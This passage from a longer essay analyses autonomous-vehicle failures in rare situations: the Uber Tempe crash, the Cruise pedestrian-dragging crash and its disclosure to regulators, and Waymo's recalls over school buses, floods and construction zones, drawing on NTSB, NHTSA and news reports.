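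End-to-end training weakens this effect. If perception passes the planner a long list of learned numbers instead of a single word, the list may retain some of what distinguishes a person pushing a bicycle from a person riding one. But an end-to-end system keeps that information only if doing so reduced the error in training, so it can still learn shortcuts.

### Would more driving solve it?

Engineers usually respond to such a failure by collecting more examples of whatever the system got wrong. Cummings doubts this is practical, since every new sensor or set of conditions requires more data, and she compares it to plugging a leaking dyke with a finger. Companies with large fleets can reply that they collect examples continuously.

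A simple calculation shows what they are up against. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of unusual situation and that a car meets each kind once per 100 million miles on average. Any one of them is extremely rare, but together they come up once every 10,000 miles. If the encounters are independent, the chance that a fleet has never met a particular kind after $m$ million miles is

$$P(\text{never met}) = e^{-m/100}$$

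At 170 million miles, roughly the distance Waymo's cars have covered without a driver, this gives $e^{-1.7}$, or about 18 per cent. About 1,800 of the 10,000 kinds would still be new to the fleet. It would meet one of them for the first time about every 55,000 miles, or about 18 a week if it covers a million miles a week. About half of the 10,000 kinds would have come up at most once, which is very little to learn from if a model needs thousands of examples.

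More driving helps in this example. After 460 million miles, the fleet would have missed only 1 per cent of the kinds. But the example assumes all the kinds are equally rare. If another 10,000 kinds each came up once per billion miles, the fleet would have missed 84 per cent of those after 170 million miles.

The best reply to this argument is that a system that can generalise need not have met every kind of situation. The similarities it has learned determine which situations it treats as the same kind. A system that goes by colour and shape treats children climbing out of a yellow bus and children climbing out of a white van as two kinds. If it has learned that children leaving a vehicle may cross the road, it treats them as one, and experience with either prepares it for the other. The figure of 10,000 could then shrink to a few hundred. Simulation also helps, because engineers can generate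 thousands of versions of a scene that the fleet has met once or that someone has imagined.

There is good evidence that driving models improve with scale. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Mustafa Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo trained models of various sizes on 500,000 hours of driving. Performance improved as a power law of the computing used for training, so each tenfold increase in computing cut the error by roughly the same proportion. Performance also improved with scale in simulations where the models' choices affected what happened next. The group found that the best way to use additional computing was to increase model size about one and a half times as fast as the amount of data.

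These are averages over ordinary driving, though, and rare situations hardly affect them. In the example above, an unusual situation comes up once per 10,000 miles. If it lasts ten seconds and the car averages 25 mph, such situations take up about seven millionths of the driving time, so the average error could halve even if the car handled them no better. To show that scale solves the problem, researchers would have to leave whole kinds of situation out of training and measure how well larger models handle them.

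Extensive driving does not guarantee that a system handles common situations. School buses are common on American streets, yet Waymo's cars were still passing stopped ones in January 2026.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo XC90 belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself north along N. Mill Avenue in Tempe. Uber was still developing and testing the automated driving system, so an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise. A 49-year-old woman was walking a bicycle across the road from the left, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

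The sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision, when she was about 350 feet away, and the system tracked something at her position until impact. The table is based on data from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
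| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other by turns | Along the left lane and stationary by turns |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

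None of these predicted paths takes her across the road. One reason is that Uber's software ignored an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. The software needed at least two positions to work out which way something was moving. After each change it had only one, and it usually predicted that she would stay where she was.

When a label lasted long enough for a history to build up, the software's prediction followed the assumption attached to that label. The software gave vehicles and bicycles in a lane the goal of travelling along it. It gave "other" objects no goal, treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way. At 3.9 seconds, for example, it combined her recent positions with the goal for a vehicle and predicted that she would continue up the left lane.

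The system had a "pedestrian" label but never applied it to her. Even if it had, it would not have given her the goal of crossing the road, because it assigned that goal only near crosswalks. It could still have predicted a crossing from her speed and direction if it had continuously labelled her a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the design did not account for jaywalkers.

Uber knew about this kind of situation and had examples of it, but its prediction software had no way to represent them. The company's cars had driven that test route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

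A person would have recognised someone walking a bicycle across a road, partly from the relation between the woman and the bicycle (beside it, not on it). In that respect the case fits Mitchell's argument. But the car could have avoided her without recognising this. Software that had no categories and only joined up her successive positions would have shown an object moving steadily towards the car's lane. Tempe is therefore only weak evidence that cars need analogy, though it is strong evidence that labels can do harm.

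#### The second before braking

The software first predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. By then the car could no longer steer round the pedestrian, and stopping in time would have taken harder braking than the 7 m/s² that Uber allowed. In such an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over, but it did not alert the operator when that second began. Uber had introduced the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason, but in this case the delay made the failure to stop worse.

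When the second was over, the car was still doing 40.5 mph. The system was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent a collision altogether, not merely to soften one, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. By the stopping formula, steady braking at 7 m/s² over the last 22 m or so would have reduced the impact speed to below 20 mph. (This ignores the time the brakes take to bite, and Uber's limit on how abruptly the system could apply them.)

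The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber had it switch off whenever the ADS was on, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real results might have been somewhat worse, but closed-course tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety group, gave similar results.

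#### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving, including from 6 seconds to 1 second before impact. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and prevent the crash.

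The NTSB also blamed Uber for relying on the operator. People are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and they tend to get worse as it becomes more reliable. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. It had cameras facing the operators but seldom checked the recordings, and it had no safety division. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of operators as contributing causes, along with Arizona's lax supervision of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs.

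Misrecognition still mattered, despite its low place in this ranking. The NTSB expected a system in development to make mistakes, and asked what should have caught them. In a car without an operator, nobody would have been there to catch the same perception errors.

Uber stopped testing on all public roads the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there a week later. When it resumed that December, it tested only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 mph and with two people in each car. The software now kept an object's history when its label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross the road at any location. Uber also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to make a collision less severe, and left Volvo's braking switched on. It reported no increase in false alarms, at least at 25 mph.

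In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The software's designers knew about this crash, so the result is to be expected, and it doesn't show how the software would have handled a different situation they hadn't anticipated.

### San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, had no operators in its cars by the time of its worst crash. Afterwards it commissioned a legal report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical one from the engineering consultancy Exponent, and filed both with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Philip Koopman (2024), an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, combined the two reports into a single timeline. The times below come from the filing and from Koopman.

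At about 9:29 pm on October 2, 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light at 5th and Market Streets. A woman stepped into the far crosswalk against the signal. The Cruise car's software correctly predicted that she would be out of its lane by the time it arrived, and the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she crossed in front of it. Oncoming traffic then forced her to stop in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph. She went up onto its bonnet and roof, and 2.1 seconds later landed in front of the Cruise car.

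#### Nothing in the lane yet

Until the woman landed in its lane, the Cruise car's path was clear and no signal required it to stop. The situation still called for stopping, because a person hit by a car in the next lane may end up in yours. The software had tracked the woman and the Nissan, and 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, it had predicted paths for them that were consistent with their hitting each other. But the planner compared each of those paths only with the Cruise car's own path, and did not check whether the woman and the Nissan might collide.

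This is the clearest case so far of a missing relation. The software had identified both objects correctly but did not represent what one was about to do to the other. Exponent listed the failure to anticipate that the woman might enter the lane as a contributing factor.

Exponent and Koopman disagree about how much difference it made. According to Exponent, the car would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds before contact to miss her, which was when she landed 21.5 feet ahead of it. The car sent its braking command 0.25 seconds before contact and hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, since people typically take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. Koopman objects that the car could have stopped in time, and that the industry advertises superhuman reactions.

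A car that reacted only after the pedestrian landed would have had no time for processing, so Exponent is closer to the truth on that narrow point. But a system that treated the Nissan's impact as a reason to brake would have had 2.1 seconds to brake. Exponent's conclusion that the crash may have been unavoidable even then is hard to reconcile with its own deadline of 0.78 seconds.

#### A side impact

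The car's left front wheel ran over the woman, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after first contact. It started moving again a twentieth of a second later. It drove about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph with her trapped underneath before its final stop, 8.8 seconds after first contact.

Exponent traced this second movement to a misclassified collision. The software used its track of the nearby object to classify the collision, and that track put the woman in the wrong place. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* recounts that she had dropped out of the lidar's view. The software concluded that something had hit the side of the car. It was designed to respond to a side collision by pulling over into the outermost lane, but this collision called for an emergency stop. Pulling over makes sense after a scrape with another car because it clears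 the road. As in Tempe, the software applied an assumption that suits the usual case for the label it had chosen.

The car was already in the outermost lane, where its rules allowed it to stop. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software determined that the car still had to move.

Exponent ruled out the "pedestrian" label as the cause, although it had been coming and going during the last two seconds before the impact. The software responded to a collision with any object other than a vehicle as if the object were a pedestrian, so the label made no difference after the impact. The position the software assigned to the person did make a difference. A car can register that it may have hit a person and still drive off if it has located the person in the wrong place.

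A camera on the left side had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software detected them briefly but neither labelled nor tracked them. At 3.8 seconds one wheel began to spin because her body was resisting the car's movement. The mismatch between the wheels eventually put the car into a fault state, which made it stop, but it never recognised that someone was underneath. Without the fault, by Koopman's reading of the reports, it might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

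Exponent compared the car with an attentive human driver and found that it fell short. Such a driver, it wrote, would have known that there had been an impact and would not have driven on "without further investigating the situation". A driver wouldn't need to have seen the woman go under the car to suspect it, because she had been in front of it, there was a bump, and then she was out of sight.

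Koopman describes the car as behaving as if it had forgotten the woman. *Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving* (Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan, 2020) had proposed a way to prevent this kind of lapse. When a tracked cyclist disappears behind a turning car, the program described in the paper keeps the cyclist in its model of the scene and looks for an explanation, such as the car blocking the view or the detector missing the cyclist. A system that had to explain the woman's disappearance would at least have had a reason to keep the car stopped. But the program was tested on standard collections of street video, which measure how well a program tracks objects, so whether it would have kept the Cruise car still is an open question.

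If the car had waited, people could also have helped. Cruise's remote assistance staff connected to it within about 5 seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. One of them later recalled that you could "see and hear the bumps". Koopman argues that after such a collision the car should not move until a remote agent approves.

#### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise's handling of the crash may have harmed the company more than the crash itself. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. That day Cruise met with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the federal road safety agency and other officials. Its staff played or tried to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but they did not mention it because they assumed officials would see it for themselves. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection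 probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. In early messages to some of the regulators, Cruise said only that the car had stopped after hitting her, according to Fortune (2024).

On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation. Cruise acknowledges that one of the stated reasons was its failure to disclose the dragging. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension "a proverbial self-inflicted wound" and blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but it found no proof that anyone had intended to mislead them. The firm was working for both Cruise and General Motors, and it did not interview the regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) also noticed that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but has nothing on those at General Motors.

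Cruise halted its robotaxi service, its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed other leaders and cut 24 per cent of its workforce. By January 2024 it faced inquiries by two California agencies, the federal road safety agency, the Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024.

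## The stopped school bus

School districts in Austin and Atlanta recorded more than 30 cases of Waymo's driverless cars illegally passing stopped school buses between May 2025 and January 2026. A stopped school bus should be easier to handle than the situations Uber's and Cruise's cars met, which their engineers had not provided for. The law specifies what drivers must do, and the bus has lights and signs to remind them. In most of the cases described in detail, the car had already slowed or stopped for the bus.

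### What the law asks, and what varies

Every US state requires cars travelling in either direction to stop for a school bus on a two-lane road without a median (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). The rules for wider roads and roads with medians vary by state. In Texas, drivers must stay stopped for as long as the bus shows its signals, whereas after stopping at a stop sign they may go once the way is clear.

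Almost everything else can change from one bus to the next. A car may meet the bus head-on, come up behind it, or reach it from a side street on the right, where the bus hides the stop arm. Many buses flash amber lamps before a stop and red ones during it, and a flashing lamp is dark for part of each cycle. The buses also differ. A Waymo car passed a Thomas Built bus on January 12, 2026, and another incident two days later involved an International bus on a special-needs route.

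Other drivers often set a bad example by illegally passing stopped school buses. Blad cites a survey-based estimate of 42 million such passes a year in the United States. Cameras on Austin's buses record a little over 7,000 a year, down from 10,000 to 12,000, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

The danger to children crossing the road stays the same throughout. This similarity is relational, but a driver who sees the lamps and stop arms shouldn't have to work it out.

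### From Atlanta to the recall

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street on the bus's right. Children were getting off. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended its stop arm and its crossing control arm, a bar at the front that keeps children from walking too close to the bonnet. The car stopped, then steered right to clear the bus's front corner, turned left across the front of the bus near the children, and drove down the bus's left side past the stop arm.

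The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, learned of the incident from a media report. It opened an investigation on October 17 and described the manoeuvre in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Since Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened. According to EVMagz, Waymo said the bus was partly blocking the way. The car probably had a poor view of the bus's signals from the side street, but that wouldn't explain why it kept going once it was in front of the bus.

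The Atlanta case prompted the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) to check its own recordings. The district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who pass illegally. An assistant chief of the district's police said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that bus drivers had not reported any Waymo cars. But FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the cameras recorded 19 passes by Waymo cars between August 19, the first day of school, and November 14.

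Waymo wrote to the district on November 5 that software updates were in place to solve the problem. The district's lawyers replied on November 20, in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that five of the 19 violations had occurred since Waymo's letter. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the Waymo car and was still in the road when the car drove past the bus. The district demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused.

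Those five violations do not show that the new software failed, because the cars involved may still have been running the old version. Waymo installed the update in stages between November 5 and November 17, and the last of the 19 violations was on November 14. A violation on December 1 is stronger evidence of a failure, because the installation had ended by then. In Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*, a school official says that the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before the car passed it.

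By then NHTSA was pressing Waymo as well. On November 24 the head of its defects office asked in an email whether Waymo had fixed the software and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on December 2, and the company announced it three days later. Waymo believed that the updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*).

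The recall, filed on December 10, covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo owned all of them and had finished updating them on November 17, so nobody had to bring a car in for repair. The filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), in effect formally described a defect that Waymo considered solved. Waymo linked the defect to 12 citations, all between September 25 and November 14, and to no collisions.

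### After the fix

The district had counted 20 violations by December 11, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). That month it also helped Waymo investigate. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, had offered buses and a parking lot for testing. He provided seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour session, and Waymo brought two cars.

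A session like this can show whether the software recognises the lamps and stop arms of each kind of bus. It is less suited to finding mistakes that depend on moving traffic or on the software's predictions of what other vehicles will do. Neither side has published results. Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News that Waymo's cars had "another two or three violations" afterwards.

On December 19 a Waymo car drove through an opposing lane while a child was preparing to cross the street to a waiting bus with its stop arm out. More incidents followed on January 12 and 14. The district had counted 24 incidents by mid-January, though Blad's article of January 29 gives 23. Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025.

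The fix seems to have helped somewhat in Austin. The school district counted 19 violations in the first twelve and a half weeks of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. It counted five more in the roughly eight weeks after the fix, or about 0.6 a week. But schools were closed for part of those eight weeks, and the number of Waymo cars on the road may have changed.

Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, responded in January that the company's cars safely handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country. He said that none of the incidents had involved a collision, and that he was confident Waymo's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. The public figures aren't enough to check that comparison. If a school year has 36 weeks, 7,000 illegal passes come to about 190 a week, and Waymo's 1.5 a week is less than 1 per cent of that. Whether that is better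 than human drivers do depends on what share of the cars meeting stopped buses in Austin are Waymo's. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on December 3, asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, but the answer is not public.

### January 12, 2026

The best-documented incident happened on East Oltorf Street, and the NTSB reconstructed it partly from video. The Waymo car was travelling east, towards the bus, in the left of the two eastbound through-lanes. It was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then overtook the bus in the westbound lane next to it.

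The stopped car sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before anyone answered, a fourth vehicle passed the bus in the eastbound lane to the car's right. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, then replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, without a crash. The five other than the Waymo car evidently had human drivers.

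On March 25 another Waymo car passed an Austin bus that was loading children. The NTSB added this incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Waymo said that it cared deeply about road safety and would keep working with the district and the NTSB.

### NHTSA reopens the question

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query, numbered RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a remedy worked, and opening one is not a finding that it failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which quotes the agency's filing, reports that NHTSA identified "a large number of reported incidents" and that "a majority" of them occurred after November 17, 2025. NHTSA kept the totals confidential. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates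 if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* notes that the agency will also try to find out what caused the later incidents.

The incidents that the school districts have made public do not add up to that majority. Austin had 19 before the fix and six or seven known ones after it. Even if all nine of Atlanta's had come after the fix, which they did not, the later total would be at most 16. NHTSA therefore either knows of many incidents that the public does not, or left out some of the early ones. The first is more likely, because its December request asked Waymo for every allegation Waymo knew of and defined the behaviour broadly enough to include passing a bus that was only beginning to extend its stop arm.

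Waymo said it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. If this is right, it is encouraging, especially since it covers the start of a new school year. But those months also include the summer holiday, and a car can pass a bus illegally without anyone issuing a citation. The first event that Waymo traced to the recalled defect, on September 22, 2025, did not lead to a citation. Waymo also said it would answer NHTSA's questions and welcomed discussion of how recalls should work for software that can be updated over time, according to Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. The query was still open on November 20.

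### Why the cars set off again

A car that stops for a school bus and then drives on has usually detected the bus. The recall covered cars that were "stopped or stopping" before they went ahead, and the cars in Atlanta and on East Oltorf Street both stopped first. Hafezizadeh said that some cars never stopped, so detection may have failed in those cases. In the others, the software failed to keep the car stopped. He said that the cars treated a school bus "like a stop sign", which describes their behaviour well, whatever the software was doing.

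#### Planning logic

Waymo's own explanation concerns prediction and planning. Its cars are designed to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release of August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After the update, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes determined that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved to clear the path. The fix made staying stopped for an active school bus take precedence over getting out of the way.

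On this account, the software recognised the bus but misjudged why it was standing still. A bus may have stopped because another car is blocking it or because children are boarding, and the two situations can look much the same from a distance but call for opposite responses. Like the failures Mitchell describes, the error concerns cause and effect. But Waymo's remedy was to set which of two known rules takes priority, and that needs no analogy. If that had ended the problem, the case would count against the idea that cars need analogy to handle school buses.

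The fix did not end the problem, and Waymo's explanation never covered every incident. The district counted 19 violations by mid-November, but Waymo linked only 12 citations to the defect. Atlanta's count starts in May, three months before the release Waymo blamed. Some of the remaining incidents may have had other causes from the start. The fix would not have removed those causes unless the "other enhancements" Waymo installed with it happened to address them.

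#### Reading the lamps

The question the car sent on January 12 is the best public evidence that the software has trouble recognising a school bus's signals. The software had apparently detected a possible school bus but could not determine whether its signals were on, even though the red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The filing for the December recall does not mention misread lights. A week before that filing, NHTSA had asked Waymo how its cars detect and classify stopped school buses.

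A small error rate is enough to cause trouble when a car has to wait. Suppose the software checks the lamps ten times a second and wrongly reads them as off once in every 1,000 checks, and that the errors are independent. A bus that loads for a minute gives it 600 checks. The chance of at least one false "off" is

$$1 - 0.999^{600} \approx 0.45$$

A car that started moving again at the first "off" reading would pass almost half the buses it had correctly stopped for. Engineers could require 20 "off" readings in a row, which would make this failure extremely rare if the errors were independent. They usually aren't, because glare or a passing lorry can spoil many consecutive readings.

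A safer design would keep the car waiting until the software detected that the lamps were off and the stop arm had folded back. The car would then stay stopped if its view of the bus was lost or uncertain. But it would also sometimes wait needlessly, for instance if a lorry hid the bus while the bus finished loading. Waymo's features for priority vehicles exist partly to avoid obstruction by stopped cars, so this design would conflict with that aim.

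Waymo has had a similar problem with police officers. In November 2026 it announced a recall after a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions at a junction before something temporarily obstructed the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Here too, the software may have stopped following an instruction when it could no longer see the person giving it, but the public description is brief and allows other explanations.

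#### Following the traffic

A network that learns from human driving could learn to treat moving traffic as a sign that it may go. That sign would be unreliable around stopped school buses, because people often pass them illegally. Four vehicles passed the bus on January 12 before the Waymo car did, and Blad notes that other security videos show human drivers passing buses alongside Waymo's cars.

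However, there is no public evidence that the other vehicles influenced the software. On January 12 the car stayed stopped while all four passed, and it moved only after the agent answered. In the incident with the student still in the road, the district wrote that the Waymo car drove through a crosswalk and a junction where all the other vehicles had stopped, so copying them would have kept it still. NHTSA asked Waymo for video showing each car's planned path and the predicted paths of the vehicles around it. That video could show whether other traffic played a part, but it is not public.

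#### Advice from a person

The remote agent's answer on January 12 was wrong, and the car set off after receiving it. The car would probably have waited if the agent had said "Yes", so the answer likely contributed to the incident, but it cannot be the whole explanation. A car that had read the signals correctly would not have needed the agent's answer. And if remote staff only advise, as Waymo maintains, the software accepted a "No" while two stop arms were extended in front of the car.

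The NTSB has not said what the agent could see, including whether the picture was clear or showed the lamps over several seconds. A single still image could have caught the lamps between flashes, though it should still have shown the stop arms. It is also not publicly known whether remote agents were involved in the other incidents. NHTSA had asked Waymo about this in December, more than a month before the East Oltorf Street incident, and had also asked what criteria an agent uses to decide whether a car may pass a stopped bus.

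The NTSB has published only preliminary information and has not determined a probable cause for any of the incidents, although some headlines presented its account as a finding of human error. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the NTSB's report to take 12 to 24 months.

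## Floods, closed ramps, railway crossings and school drop-off

A driver at a flooded road has to judge from the water whether to go on, because there are no lamps or stop arms. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed down but still drove in. According to local reports cited in Landymore's *Waymo Admits Its Robotaxis Have a Small Issue With Driving Into Floodwaters*, the flood swept the car into Salado Creek, where it stayed for four days.

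### Water on the road

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in 2026. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company wrote that on faster roads its cars "may slow but not stop" when they detect a flooded lane that may be impassable, and it left the field for the cause blank.

A careful driver estimates the depth of floodwater by comparing its level with things whose height she knows, such as a submerged kerb or the wheels of the car ahead. If the water is flowing across the road, she infers that it will push anything that enters it. Cameras and lidar mostly detect the surface of muddy water, which doesn't directly show where the road is underneath. Software with a detailed map of road heights could in principle compare those heights with the water level.

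Slowing down gave the car in San Antonio little protection, because water deep enough to float a car can carry it away at any speed. Slowing is otherwise a sensible response to most obstacles a car is unsure about, since it makes a collision less harmful and gives the car more time to identify the obstacle.

A simple model shows how software can detect a hazard and still drive on. Suppose it estimates a probability $p$ that the water is impassable. Driving in does harm $H$ if it is, and stopping does harm $S$ if it isn't. Stopping is the better choice when $pH > (1-p)S$, or

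$$p > \frac{S}{S + H}$$

If driving into a deep flood is 200 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever $p$ is above 1/201, or about 0.5 per cent. A needless stop is more dangerous on a fast road because of the traffic behind. If that makes it ten times as bad, the threshold rises to 10/210, or nearly 5 per cent. This calculation might explain why Waymo's defect was confined to faster roads, but the company has not described how its software decides whether to stop.

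Lowering the threshold for stopping makes needless stops more likely. Landymore also mentions footage of a Waymo car that stopped in the middle of a busy road in Austin because of a shallow puddle and held up the traffic behind it.

#### The interim limits

On the day of the San Antonio incident, Waymo restricted its cars' operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. These limits make a car less likely to encounter a flood, but they don't change how it responds to one.

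On May 20 an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Waymo uses National Weather Service alerts to prepare its cars for bad weather. CarScoops' *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Can't Stop Diving Into Floods* reports Waymo's explanation that rain fell so quickly that the car was stuck before the weather service had issued an alert. Waymo then halted its robotaxis in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. Its San Antonio service had been paused since April.

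It is unclear whether a final fix exists. In its May 11 letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing one. When rides resumed in San Antonio in September, the cars had new software to improve how they detect floodwater and adjust their route, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). Waymo opened the service to everyone in the city in October, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026). Neither outlet describes the new software as the recall's final fix. Better detection alone would not be enough, because the car in April had detected the water.

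Waymo still relies on keeping its cars off the road in bad weather. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that the company suspended its San Francisco Bay Area service in November before a series of storms, after several cars stalled in heavy rain the previous week. Waymo said the pause would help keep routes clear for emergency crews, so it doesn't necessarily mean the company distrusts its flood software.

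### Closed ramps and lanes

Waymo's cars also drove into freeway construction zones, and kept doing so after two attempts to prevent it. The first two rows of the table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covered 3,871 vehicles. The other rows come from Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo did next |
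|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six events in Phoenix, cars passed signs closing a ramp and entered planned construction zones | Restricted freeway driving until it had better information about closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | Restricted freeway driving again, decided on a recall on June 8, and updated all cars between June 16 and June 29 |
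| October 1 to November 6 | Eight incidents in closed lanes | |
| November 9 | Three more | Left freeways nationwide and filed a second recall |

In Phoenix, drivers could tell from signs that the ramp was closed, but Waymo reported that its cars did not recognise them. It is unclear from the filing whether the software missed the signs or detected and misread them.

The Bay Area events are closer to the kind of failure Mitchell describes. Cones on a freeway often stand far enough apart for a car to pass between them. A planner that only avoids obstacles would treat them as small objects with usable gaps. A driver sees that the cones form a line and infers that it separates traffic from people at work. Her inference depends on the arrangement, since a single cone at the roadside would not close anything.

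But Waymo said that in the Bay Area events, its software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. In some cases the software may therefore have detected the lane closure and entered the lane anyway to avoid another hazard. Elliot Slade, a passenger, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. This fits the explanation about priorities, but a passenger can't tell what the software recognised.

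The June update addressed both causes. It improved recognition of construction zones, ranked them above other hazards, and made the car slow down when it might already be inside one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave its remote assistance staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

The autumn incidents came after all of this. According to Rivers, on November 10, a day after the three incidents on November 9, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were driving slowly across the freeway to hold back traffic. It briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked that too. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways, calling their driverless operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The second recall covers 4,488 vehicles. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Waymo said that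 its cars had entered closed lanes in unusual circumstances, without collisions or injuries, and that it was still working on a remedy.

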